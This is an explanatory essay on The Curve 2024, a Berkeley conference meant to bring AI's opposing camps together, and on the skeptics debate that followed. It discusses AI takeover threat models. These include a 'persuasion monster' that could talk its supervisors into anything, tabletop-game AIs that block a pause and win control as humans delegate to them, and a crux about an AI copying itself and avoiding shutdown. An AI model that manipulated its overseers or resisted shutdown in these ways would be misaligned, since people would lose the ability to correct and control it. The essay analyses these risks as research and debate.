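# The Curve 2024: an attempt to get AI's opposing camps talking

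## What was The Curve, and what did its organisers want?

The Curve was a conference on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that ran from 22 to 24 November 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. Its organisers wanted people who disagreed about AI, and often argued about it online, to spend a weekend talking in person. Rachel Weinberg founded and ran the conference with the team behind Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform linked to the prediction market Manifold. The Golden Gate Institute for AI did not run the 2024 event, though it often gets the credit. Weinberg co-founded that think tank the following year, as her co-founder Steve Newman explained in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*.

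### The camps in late 2024

The public argument about AI had three recognisable sides. The announcement of *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences*, a Berkman Klein Center event at Harvard, lists them as accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics.

People in the AI safety camp think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they work to prevent one. A system might pursue its own goals and escape human control, or it might follow instructions and help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Many in the camp expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Some want to slow or halt development, while others work inside the leading companies, hoping to make the systems safe as they are built.

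Accelerationists want AI developed faster and oppose most limits on it. Their label, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied the safety camp with many of its members and much of its money. They call an opponent a "decel". The progress movement, which studies how societies get richer and wants more of it, is close to them but milder. A speaker in Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* said, deliberately oversimplifying, that effective altruists worry about what could go wrong with a new technology while the progress movement is excited about what could go right. The speaker suspected a difference of temperament, "extremely difficult to get underneath via rational argument". If so, better arguments alone would not bring the two groups together, but spending time together still might.

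An AI skeptic doubts that current methods will lead to very powerful AI, or that the industry's claims are sound. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who went to The Curve, set out the skeptics' reasoning in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in order to attack it. In his account, skeptics argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, predict text without understanding concepts as people do, and that making them bigger had begun to bring smaller gains. They thought these limits came from the method itself, so companies might never overcome them and investors would probably never recover their money. Newton, who opposed this view, called it "AI is fake and sucks". He sorted AI's critics into this camp and his own, which holds that AI is "real and dangerous". Willison (2024) reported in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Benjamin Riley had replied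 to Newton, calling the two-way split a misleading oversimplification and proposing at least nine groups instead. Willison was content with his place among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who think AI's capabilities are worth understanding and enjoy finding its flaws.

Accelerationists and the safety camp therefore share a belief that many skeptics reject: that the current line of research leads somewhere momentous. People who work on policy, in government or at think tanks, shared no such belief. They came from all sides and argued about the narrower questions of which law to pass, whom it should target and what body should enforce it. For much of 2024, that argument centred on one California bill.

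### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Nathan Labenz went through the bill's provisions as of spring 2024 in the *Emergency Pod* episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. The duties were meant to prevent mass casualties, or damage of $500 million or more to such things as critical infrastructure. The bill covered a model if its training took 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), or if its developer could reasonably expect it to be as powerful as a model trained on that scale.

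If the developer had good technical grounds for calling the model safe in advance, it could go ahead with few requirements. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft during training, keep the ability to shut it down, and test it afterwards. If the tests still left doubt, it could release the model only with safeguards. It also stayed responsible for versions that other people made after release. Labenz thought this was one of the more contentious parts because it affected open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters for anyone to run and alter.

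Some of the bill's opponents online called it a sweeping power grab against technology, or a ploy by established companies to keep out competitors. Labenz rejected both charges and invited Nathan Calvin and Dean Ball, who disagreed about the bill, to debate its contents. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank affiliated with George Mason University. Newman, who had helped create what became Google Docs, joined them as someone trying to raise the standard of the discussion.

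Ball argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing, and that there is no department of electricity to police how people use it. He thought industries that feared competition from AI would use a central regulator against it. In his view, the United States had regulated nuclear power nearly out of existence after real accidents, whereas AI had not yet had a disaster like Chernobyl. He added that the Chinese Communist Party would not care whether it qualified for an exemption under Californian law.

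Calvin agreed that the law should usually pursue misuse and leave the tool alone, as it does with email. But he made an exception for the few technologies whose worst uses are devastating. Governments impose duties on whoever enriches nuclear material, for example, rather than waiting for a terrorist to use plutonium. Because companies were under great commercial pressure to release quickly, he did not want to leave testing to their goodwill. He also denied that the bill created a central regulator, an idea he had doubts about himself. The bill set up no licensing and relied mostly on liability, enforced by the state's attorney general. Ball was unpersuaded. The bill's new Frontier Model Division could change the computing threshold, and it would be funded by fees and fines from the companies it oversaw. He thought this funding invited capture by the industry and freed the division from the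 legislature's yearly budget.

Newman then asked whether they were debating how to write the bill or whether there was a problem at all. Ball said there was a problem. He worried about an attack that took down a power grid for a long period, but not much about a model that formed its own motives and tried to kill everyone. He and Calvin both praised new federal rules that require publicly funded life scientists to use DNA-synthesis providers that screen orders against a database of known threats. So they agreed that some rule should apply before the final misuse, and the dispute narrowed to how early. Ball would regulate the machine that makes the DNA. He said regulating the AI model was "like regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". Calvin thought the largest models were dangerous enough to need their own rules.

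The choice of guests helps to explain how they got that far. Labenz remarked that everyone on the call was enthusiastic about technology and wary of government overreach, and that nobody held the view, which he had seen online, that human extinction would be no great loss because machines might be worthier. Newman thought the first step was to bring in people with a positive attitude who were willing to engage. Choosing guests this way makes for a better conversation but leaves out the people whose positions are furthest apart. The Curve's organisers would face the same choice on a larger scale.

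The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. On 4 October, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed Newsom's reasons and where AI safety policy might go next in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. Ball was again among the speakers. The Curve opened seven weeks after that discussion.

### What the organisers promised

The organisers titled their page for sponsors *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, alluding to the trouble they saw with discussion on Twitter, now X, where the standard limit for a post is 280 characters. They planned to gather "150 people who are working to shape the trajectory of transformative AI" for two and a half days to "discuss, debate, learn, and collaborate". The guests were to include engineers and researchers at the leading AI companies, safety researchers, policy analysts, journalists,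 bloggers, founders, academics, investors and grantmakers. The organisers promised a mix of opinions, with "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike".

Two of the four groups in that last list come from the cautious side. The other two, open source and progress, are the closest to accelerationists, whom the list does not name. It also omits skeptics. The invitation addressed people who were steering "the most important technology of our time", a description of AI that many skeptics would dispute.

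Two writers who attended described the aim more sharply. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, wrote that the goal was to bring those worried about AI together with people of other views, "including e/acc types", in the hope of better discussions. Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, belongs to the worried side, and his description has the others joining that side. Newton first wrote that the idea was for engineers, safety researchers, academics, nonprofit leaders and people with government experience to discuss the biggest questions in AI: whether it threatens human existence, whether and how governments should regulate it, whether development should slow down or speed up, whether it is a matter of national security, and when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In his second account, which he introduced with an "if", the idea was "to produce thoughtful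 collisions between e/accs and decels".

Whether the conference succeeded depends largely on which of these one takes as the aim. A conference that promises breadth succeeds when an engineer, an official and a reporter learn something from one another, but one that promises collisions needs committed accelerationists to attend and be ready to argue. Mowshowitz and Newton both later judged The Curve partly by whether it had them.

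### Who organised it, and who could come

Scott Alexander, whose blog has a large following in the safety camp, posted a notice for the event in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 352*. He attributed it to "the Manifold/Manifest/Manifund team" and listed tickets at $100 for students and $300 to $800 for everyone else. A standard sponsorship package cost $10,000. The organisers invited the "vast majority" of attendees, but anyone could apply through a link in the notice.

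The organisers planned for 150 people, but 220 came, according to Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). Newman gives a looser figure of "several hundred" in Second Thoughts. Exactly who attended is harder to establish, because The Curve's *Past editions* lists the 2024 and 2025 guests together. Testimonials from the first year show that Ball attended, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress.

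Selecting guests was a change for this team. In June 2024 Weinberg ran Manifest, a festival about forecasting and prediction markets, also at Lighthaven, with Saul Munn and Austin Chen. The Manifest website listed all three as working at Manifund, with Chen as its chief executive. *Manifesting Manifest* (Weinberg, 2024) reports that the festival drew some six hundred people and that one of Chen's principles was to invite everyone. He thought many excellent guests would fail an admissions screen. Five months later the same circle chose most of The Curve's guests by hand. Open admission suits a festival whose visitors already like one another's company, but it would have been a poor way to balance the camps, since most people who hear of an event at Lighthaven come from one camp.

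The organisers had ties to that camp. Manifund mostly funds AI safety projects, according to the notes for its 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*. Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind the forum LessWrong, runs the Lighthaven campus, which its LessWrong entry calls "key in-person infrastructure for the rationality and AI safety communities". An accelerationist who accepted an invitation would therefore be joining an event whose organisers and venue were closer to the other side. But this doesn't show that the organisers slanted the invitations, and their guest list reached well beyond their friends.

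### The place and the programme

Lighthaven also suited the purpose in its layout and facilities. It is a campus of seven buildings, and Lightcone Infrastructure advertised its "cozy nooks with firepits", discussion rooms full of whiteboards, and beds for guests. People who have just disagreed in a session can keep talking outside in small groups without an audience, which is hard to do on social media. According to the attendee guide from The Curve (2024), doors opened at 2 p.m. on Friday, and a guest's badge served as the ticket for the weekend, with a bar sticker for those over 21. Mowshowitz found that there was always something else going on, and named lack of time and sleep as the biggest problem.

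The sessions included more than lectures. Ball took part in a debate on liability for AI models, which he had already discussed with Calvin on the podcast. A panel on journalism led to a smaller discussion about how to deal with journalists. There was a question-and-answer session on the prospect that "everyone dies", the outcome that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist of the safety camp, expects from superintelligence. Kokotajlo brought a tabletop exercise in which players took the roles of companies, governments and AIs and acted out a rapid rise in AI's abilities in 2026. Enough people wanted to play to fill two games. The exercise had players reason from someone else's position instead of defending their own, and it gave people from different camps something to do together besides argue. The organisers also screened a forthcoming documentary about SB 1047, which had divided many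 of their guests that year.

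## What happened when the camps met?

Mowshowitz enjoyed The Curve. In his newsletter a few days later, on Thanksgiving, he thanked the organisers, praised the conversations and said he had met at least one person he hoped would become a good friend. He also wrote that the weekend felt more like "a normal Lighthaven conference" than the one the organisers had pitched. He had expected dramatic arguments with accelerationists because of the pitch, but he saw none.

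### Friendly disagreement

Mowshowitz talked with Dean Ball about several topics, with the economist Eli Dourado about how much growth to expect, and with an attendee he calls only Anton. There was plenty of disagreement, but it stayed reasonable and friendly. The opinions that make him "want to yell and throw things" never came up. He half regretted this, because he missed a chance to hear the accelerationists' best arguments, look for common ground and learn what might convince them. He partly blamed himself for not pushing harder.

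Newton noticed the same gap. He wrote in Platformer that if the aim was a collision of camps, the event "came up a bit short". He found a lot of existential dread there and didn't think he had heard anyone say that AI development should speed up. He returned to the subject in *Is Intel Cooked?* (2024), an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he hosts with New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose. Newton thought the organisers had mostly found people who expected superintelligence very soon and were very nervous about it. Roose, who had also attended, saw several clusters of guests, with the AI safety camp the biggest by far.

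Roose also described a poster on which guests pinned their forecasts along timelines that ran to 2280. One timeline was for the date when AI could do 95 percent of today's remote work more cheaply than people, and another was for the first Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. He was surprised how many guests put even the Dyson sphere in the 2030s or 2040s. An accelerationist could make such a forecast as easily as a safety researcher, so the pins don't show the balance between those two camps. Newton felt the absence of someone who shared the forecast and welcomed it.

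The meeting may have been calm because few committed accelerationists came, or because those who came were milder in person. Anton's case supports the second explanation. Mowshowitz wrote that Anton sounds online as if he would make the maddening argument Mowshowitz was looking for, but was "totally reasonable and great" face to face. Roose said on Hard Fork that these conversations often turn bitter on social media and that it helps to bring people together in person. But good manners can't explain what Newton noticed, because a polite accelerationist would still say that AI should go faster. A shortage of accelerationists fits Newton's report better, though he could speak only for the rooms he was in.

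Anton was in the minority, and disagreed with most of the people there much more strongly than Mowshowitz did. By Mowshowitz's account, Anton got more of the experience Mowshowitz had missed, of being around people who said things Anton thought were nuts. When one camp is much larger than the others, a dissenter faces serious challenges in most conversations, but members of the large camp can go a whole weekend without one.

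A year later, in *Bending the Curve* (2025), Mowshowitz recalled that the first conference was billed as "doomers vs. accelerationists", adding that he doesn't use the word "doomers" himself. The event fell well short of that billing. But he also remembered 2024 as a time of "debating tradeoffs", which fairly describes what people like Ball and Mowshowitz have to argue about.

### An argument about persuasion

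The disagreement Mowshowitz described most fully was about persuasion, and it frustrated him. His opponents took the prospect of very powerful AI at least somewhat seriously, but they thought humans were already at or near the limit of what persuasion can do. They believed even a far more capable machine could not talk people into much more than a gifted human can, at least against the listener's own interests. This matters for AI safety because keeping a person in charge of a machine would offer little protection if the machine could talk its supervisors into almost anything.

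Mowshowitz argued that the best human persuaders prove their level of skill is possible, and that an AI could begin by imitating them. It could then surpass them by reading every signal from the listener correctly, thinking for as long as it needed before each reply, drawing on a vast store of knowledge and never making a stupid or emotional mistake. It could also rehearse a conversation with simulated people, much as game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search to try out many possible continuations and favour the moves that tend to end well. He thought the result would have to be "a persuasion monster". The only question he considered reasonable was when this ability would arrive, compared with others.

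He did not record his opponents' reasons, but a reader of his post brought up an older exchange in which the blogger Nostalgebraist had defended a similar doubt against Scott Alexander. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. But he was not sure that anything could outdo the best cult leaders in history and win over people who normally want nothing to do with cults.

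Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies on whoever thinks a quantity stops at the most extreme value observed so far. An ancient Athenian might have supposed that nothing could be colder than the coldest day in Athens. Scientists accept absolute zero as a real limit because theory and careful experiment support it, and he knew of no such evidence for a limit on manipulation. He also denied that Hubbard held the human record for manipulation, pointing out that Hitler had joined a party of fifty-five members and gone on to rule Germany.

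Alexander's reply is a good answer to anyone who is sure there is a ceiling, but it doesn't show how far persuasion could improve beyond the best humans. Mowshowitz's argument has a similar gap, because everything on his list improves the speaker, and the doubt makes most sense as a claim about listeners. They may distrust the source, have commitments they won't give up, or walk away. Rehearsal comes closest to answering this doubt, since a search might find the one approach that works on a particular person. But the simulated people would have to respond as the real ones would, and a working approach would have to exist, which is the point in dispute. The two sides needed to ask whether great persuaders fail because they lack skill or because some people won't be persuaded by anything anyone says.

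Mowshowitz convinced nobody, and he saw the irony. He found the opposing view so absurd that he didn't know where to start, which he counted as one of the ways humans are bad at persuasion. His failure is not much evidence about machines, but it is relevant to the hopes for the conference because the conditions were close to ideal. Both sides were in the same place and already agreed that AI might become very powerful. An argument with a committed accelerationist would have started from less agreement.

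### The tabletop exercise

Daniel Kokotajlo's tabletop exercise was a highlight of the weekend for Mowshowitz and the favourite session of Roose, who watched most of it without playing. It took about three hours and acted out a takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities that comes partly from AI systems doing more and more of the research. Roose dated the takeoff to 2027, not 2026.

The roles that Mowshowitz and Roose mention include the American, Chinese and Russian governments, NATO and other American allies, OpenAI, Elon Musk, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. At each of a series of checkpoints, the players established what AI could do by that date and decided how their characters would react. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a later version in which he played the AI. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, and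 his character grew more capable as the game went on, including at training still more powerful AIs.

Dice settled some of what the players could not decide. The most important roll determined whether the AIs were aligned, meaning whether they had the values people wanted. Adler, who made this roll at the start of his game, explained that it was left to chance because he and the designers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The first powerful ones might share human values by luck, or they might pursue something else.

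Mowshowitz joined the outdoor game and drew the role of OpenAI, playing its chief executive, Sam Altman. He gave the company's alignment team roughly what it insisted on and took its warnings seriously. He did no more because he didn't think the real Altman would, and he felt that even this was generous. He and others tried to take their concerns to the President, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Later there was a power struggle over a newly combined American AI project. Altman lost it on a die roll, and Mowshowitz was suddenly playing Musk.

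Roose told a similar story on Hard Fork. In the game he watched, Musk persuaded Trump to nationalise Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and put him in charge of them. The Russian player tried to steal the weights of a leading model, and the Chinese player spied on the American companies. People who are present for real decisions about AI did not find this implausible, which made Roose "sit up straight".

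Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, played the AIs in Mowshowitz's game, and Anton played them in the other. Both published reports afterwards. In response to Kulveit's report, Mowshowitz agreed that everyone would end up delegating to the AIs, without the AIs having to manipulate anybody beyond appearing helpful and aligned. A company or government that refused to delegate would expect to lose to one that did, so only a collective agreement could stop the delegation. If that is right, human supervision could fail even if those who doubt AI's powers of persuasion are correct.

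The players had paused development by the end, but the pause was too loose to work. Mowshowitz assumed that the AIs would have prevented a stricter one. The game ended well anyway because the alignment roll had given the AIs values close to what Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Mowshowitz considers misaligned AIs far more likely in such a scenario, and he judged that the game would have ended badly with them, one way or another.

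He took three lessons from it. First, the temptation to trust the AIs, and accept ruin if they turned out to be misaligned, was even stronger than he had realised. Second, people could waste good luck. The game could have gone wrong even with aligned AIs, so he thought people should prioritise not spoiling a winning position as well as rescuing a losing one, if necessary by halting. Third, the game depended a lot on assumptions about the technology, especially about when AIs became superhumanly persuasive. Running it therefore required assuming an answer to the question he had failed to settle in conversation.

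That limits what anyone can learn from the result. A good ending that depends on a die roll is no evidence that good endings are likely, since the designers chose the odds. The result depends just as much on the starting conditions. Someone who played two later versions reported that the humans won easily when a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, but that the AIs won easily when China was the cautious and competent power instead. Casting is also a problem, since Adler pointed out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. Mowshowitz also thought the AIs were the hardest role.

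Playing many times helps with some of this. Mowshowitz also recommended Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions of it, which lets them separate recurring patterns from the quirks of one group. But repetition can't correct for an assumption built into every session. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the project "validates" the alarm that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. That is too strong, because the game is designed to simulate a race between states and companies, so it can only show how players behave once they believe they are racing, not that real states and companies must race.

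The exercise is useful within those limits. Mowshowitz said it showed him which events depended on chance or choice and which ones the players kept being drawn towards. A well-meaning executive in the game found that the President had no time for him, which is hard to appreciate from an essay. The choice of players also matters, because people who already expect everyone to hand control to AIs may be quicker to do it in a game. Mowshowitz was keen to watch people with national security experience play. He had heard that the one game played by such a group was "rather hopeful in key ways".

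### The other sessions

Newton found Yudkowsky's session, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", the most memorable. People fired questions at him for about an hour. Yudkowsky, who thinks people should not build a superintelligence, told them that hiding in a cabin wouldn't save them. He said a drone might find them there, or they might start coughing one day and die soon after.

The session caused more division within the safety camp than between the camp and its opponents. Mowshowitz, who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, left aware of how much their views differ and wondering how Yudkowsky could explain himself better. Roose also thought the camp had "a messaging problem". Some people had warned that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would be dangerous, and it wasn't. They had said similar things about its successors. Roose argued that most people see scams and faked images and will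 stop listening unless the camp finds better evidence for its larger claims. He suggested, half joking, that someone should make a good film about AI doom. Newton was more impressed by the camp's record. He said its members had correctly predicted more than a decade earlier that AI models would become very powerful.

Ball's liability debate and the documentary, which features Mowshowitz, both revisited the SB 1047 fight. The journalism panel and the discussion after it produced a sharper disagreement, though not between the camps. Mowshowitz found that professional journalists had very different ideas from his about what they owe their sources and subjects. This mattered in practice because several of the guests made their living by writing about the others.

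### Praise, and changed minds

The warmest public comments about the weekend are ones the organisers chose and published to promote a new institute and a second conference. In his founding essay in Second Thoughts, Newman quoted Roose, who said the weekend felt like "an event where history was happening", and Ball, who praised the people and the quality of the debate. Dave Kasten, an AI policy consultant, said he now understood the thinking of people as different as Jack Clark, Kokotajlo and Ball in much more detail. Eric Gastfriend, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, liked the mix of "tribes" and found it surprisingly easy to talk to major figures.

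Such a selection would be unlikely to include a disappointed guest, but the details are still informative. Kasten claimed to understand other people's views better, which is a more modest and believable result than agreement. Nathan Labenz said the event "did not feel like an awkward Thanksgiving" and called it a good-faith meeting of minds, in a line that the Golden Gate Institute for AI used to advertise the 2025 conference. He described the same calm as Mowshowitz, and he counted it as a success. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that he finally had some feel for what makes Berkeley special, with its "subcultures within subcultures". That sounds like a visit to one camp's home ground, which fits what Newton and Roose said about the guests.

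Roose was more qualified on the podcast than in his one-line endorsement. He found the weekend valuable, mainly because it reminded him how sincere many of the people building AI are. One guest had stopped saving for retirement, expecting money to lose its meaning. Another was trying to get fit and attractive, on the theory that intelligence would soon confer no status. But Roose said the conference hadn't really changed his view of AI or where it was heading.

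There is little evidence that anyone changed their mind. Newman's essay cites Nathan Young's list of things he changed his mind about. The clearest first-hand case is Newton, who said on Hard Fork that he had never spent so much concentrated time with people who assumed superintelligence was close. Before the conference, he had not been fully committed to the idea that it could arrive within about five years. He left taking AI more seriously and planning to focus more of his reporting on it. The weekend moved him towards the opinion most other guests already held. He published his attack on the skeptics in Platformer that same week.

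## Were the skeptics in the room, and were they answered?

Newton's essay against the skeptics became the best-known piece of writing from the conference. He wrote in Platformer that his biggest lesson from the weekend was an "enormous disconnect" between external and internal critics of AI. He associated external critics, who write about AI on social networks and in newsletters, with the view that it is fake and sucks. Internal critics, who build AI at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic or study it as researchers, tend to think it is real and dangerous. Newton, who had just spent the weekend among internal critics, sided with them.

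### Newton's case

Newton understood the skeptics to be arguing that a flaw in the method permanently limits language models, and that investors will therefore lose heavily. He added a conclusion he thought they rarely stated, that superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, if ever, and that language models will fade as NFTs did, the digital collectibles that were briefly a craze.

He replied first that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and then that technology companies planned to spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025. He granted that investors sometimes misjudge a whole sector, as they did with crypto, but thought they were usually right. He put most weight on what AI had done in 2024, such as helping an Australian bank halve its customers' losses from scams, detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice and piecing together fragments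 of the epic of Gilgamesh.

All this is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is useless, but it doesn't answer the claim about superintelligence, because a popular and profitable technology can still stop improving. Newton answered that claim with his argument about progress. He accused the skeptics of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while practitioners raised the ceiling. His main example was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who had once sold a machine learning company to Uber. Marcus had mocked GPT-2 for its arithmetic and GPT-3 for its absurd solutions to everyday problems, but GPT-4 got all the same prompts right.

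Newton printed Marcus's emailed answers. Marcus suggested that developers had trained the newer models on his published examples, and said the models still got slight variations of them wrong. He argued that fixing one error is different from building a system that no longer makes errors of that kind. He also warned against assuming that a trend will continue: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't." He was sure that AI would improve, but thought that if generative AI did, it would probably be because developers had added something besides more data and computing power.

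Settling this dispute would take new questions, with several versions of each, because a model that had memorised the answers to the old prompts would pass as easily as one that had learned to reason.

### Two camps, or many

Marcus replied at length the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He wrote that AI is obviously real, that language models are "wildly overrated", and that they are already dangerous despite their limits. A system with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda, and a military could use an unreliable one to choose targets. He expected artificial general intelligence to arrive eventually, through new ideas and hybrid systems that used language models as one tool among many. He also agreed with Newton that governments should prepare at once, writing that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns but not the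 entire species.

Newton had conceded in his essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but complained that Marcus's arguments gave academic respectability to people who did. Marcus thought it absurd to hold him responsible for a view he rejected just because others might find his work useful. He also objected that Newton's list of achievements mixed generative AI with other kinds. This objection is substantial, because the success of a specialised medical system is weak evidence that chatbots will keep improving.

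David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, came closer to accepting the label. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he admitted that he had probably posted some version of the phrase while laughing at a headline. More seriously, he argued that generative AI is dangerous because it does not work as advertised. He distinguished two ways a technology can fail. It can work as intended but have unexpected results at scale, which he thought was the danger Newton had in mind. It can also fail because institutions come to depend on it before anyone has fixed its flaws. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, which is meant to locate gunfire from its sound. Early critics worried about privacy and assumed the system worked, but police departments spent millions on a product that made too many errors to rely on.

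Karpf thought Newton was right that skeptics seldom admit how much AI has improved. But he wanted the industry's bad predictions counted too, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would replace radiologists within five years. He proposed judging wrong predictions more harshly when they had more money and power behind them. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to scrutinise, but it doesn't help determine who is right about the technology.

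In his reply to Newton, Benjamin Riley asked whether each of his groups of skeptics thought AI was fake or that it sucked. He answered "kind of" for only one, a "neo-Luddite wing" that includes the journalist Ed Zitron. Riley pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus. Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI, a site whose writers Riley had placed in the same wing.

Newton described a real group but treated it as the whole movement. His division also combines two separate questions, how capable AI is and how much harm it can do. Marcus and Karpf both thought AI was overrated and dangerous, which fits neither of his camps.

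Newton answered his critics in a second, paywalled piece, and Karpf reported that Newton still found the framing fair. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, replied that diminishing returns meant smaller gains, and that he had never said there would be none. He listed predictions he had got right and one he had got wrong. He had not expected machines to master Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, as soon as they did. He also challenged Newton to invite him and two other critics onto Hard Fork to argue in person. The conference Newton had attended was designed to move such arguments off the internet, but this one took place in newsletters and on Bluesky.

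### Who was there

Marcus is on The Curve's published list of past participants, as are Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, the journalist Timothy Lee and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Riley counted all of them as skeptics of some kind. But the list combines 2024 and 2025, and the job titles don't show who came in which year. Dean Ball, who certainly came in 2024, is listed as a former White House official, though he didn't take that job until 2025.

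The other evidence suggests that Marcus was not there in 2024. Neither of his replies mentions attending, though he would have had an obvious reason to say so if Newton had passed up a chance to talk to him. Newton names no skeptic he met at the conference, and the exchange he describes with Marcus was by email. It is harder to tell whether Kapoor, Lee and Chiang attended. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, another reply to Newton, described the event as having a strong "AI safety" focus and complained that people often leave critics out until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore. Some guests did doubt particular abilities, like the people who argued with Mowshowitz about persuasion, but they took very powerful AI seriously, which many skeptics do not.

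### An experiment with skeptics present

More skeptics might not have changed many minds, judging by an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of structured argument between 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were experts in the field. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

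These skeptics expected AI to become powerful but doubted that it would destroy humanity. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, compared with 88 percent for the worried group. The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe", which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

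The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The skeptics' median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited how governments and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4 was released.

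Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also didn't disagree much about the near future. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, one from each group, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

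The groups differed more in what they trusted. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30 and 40 percent for a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic expected this in 2450, and the median worried participant in 2045.

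The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen people because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary conference guests might change their views more. The skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them. Participants on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

### What two years of progress settled

Karpf has since changed his mind in much that way. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, still calls himself a skeptic but accepts that AI coding tools have made "significant strides". He doesn't write code, but programmers he considers smart people with good values persuaded him by telling him the tools were useful. He called this an "interesting, but bounded, phenomenon".

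It did not stay bounded for long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, the month of Newton's essay, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve one of the subject's most famous open questions, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

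Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, but he found that even he had been too cautious. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard math test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. His "almost everyone" is a little strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7.

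These results show that language models had not reached a permanent limit in 2024. Whether or not the models understand concepts as people do, they have solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Marcus can still claim to have been partly right, because developers did add more than data and size, as he said they would have to. Todd credits progress to reinforcement learning, longer computation on each problem and software that lets models act as agents, as well as to bigger training runs. But developers built all of this on language models, and Marcus had bet that the returns from those were running out.

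His point about slight variations has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

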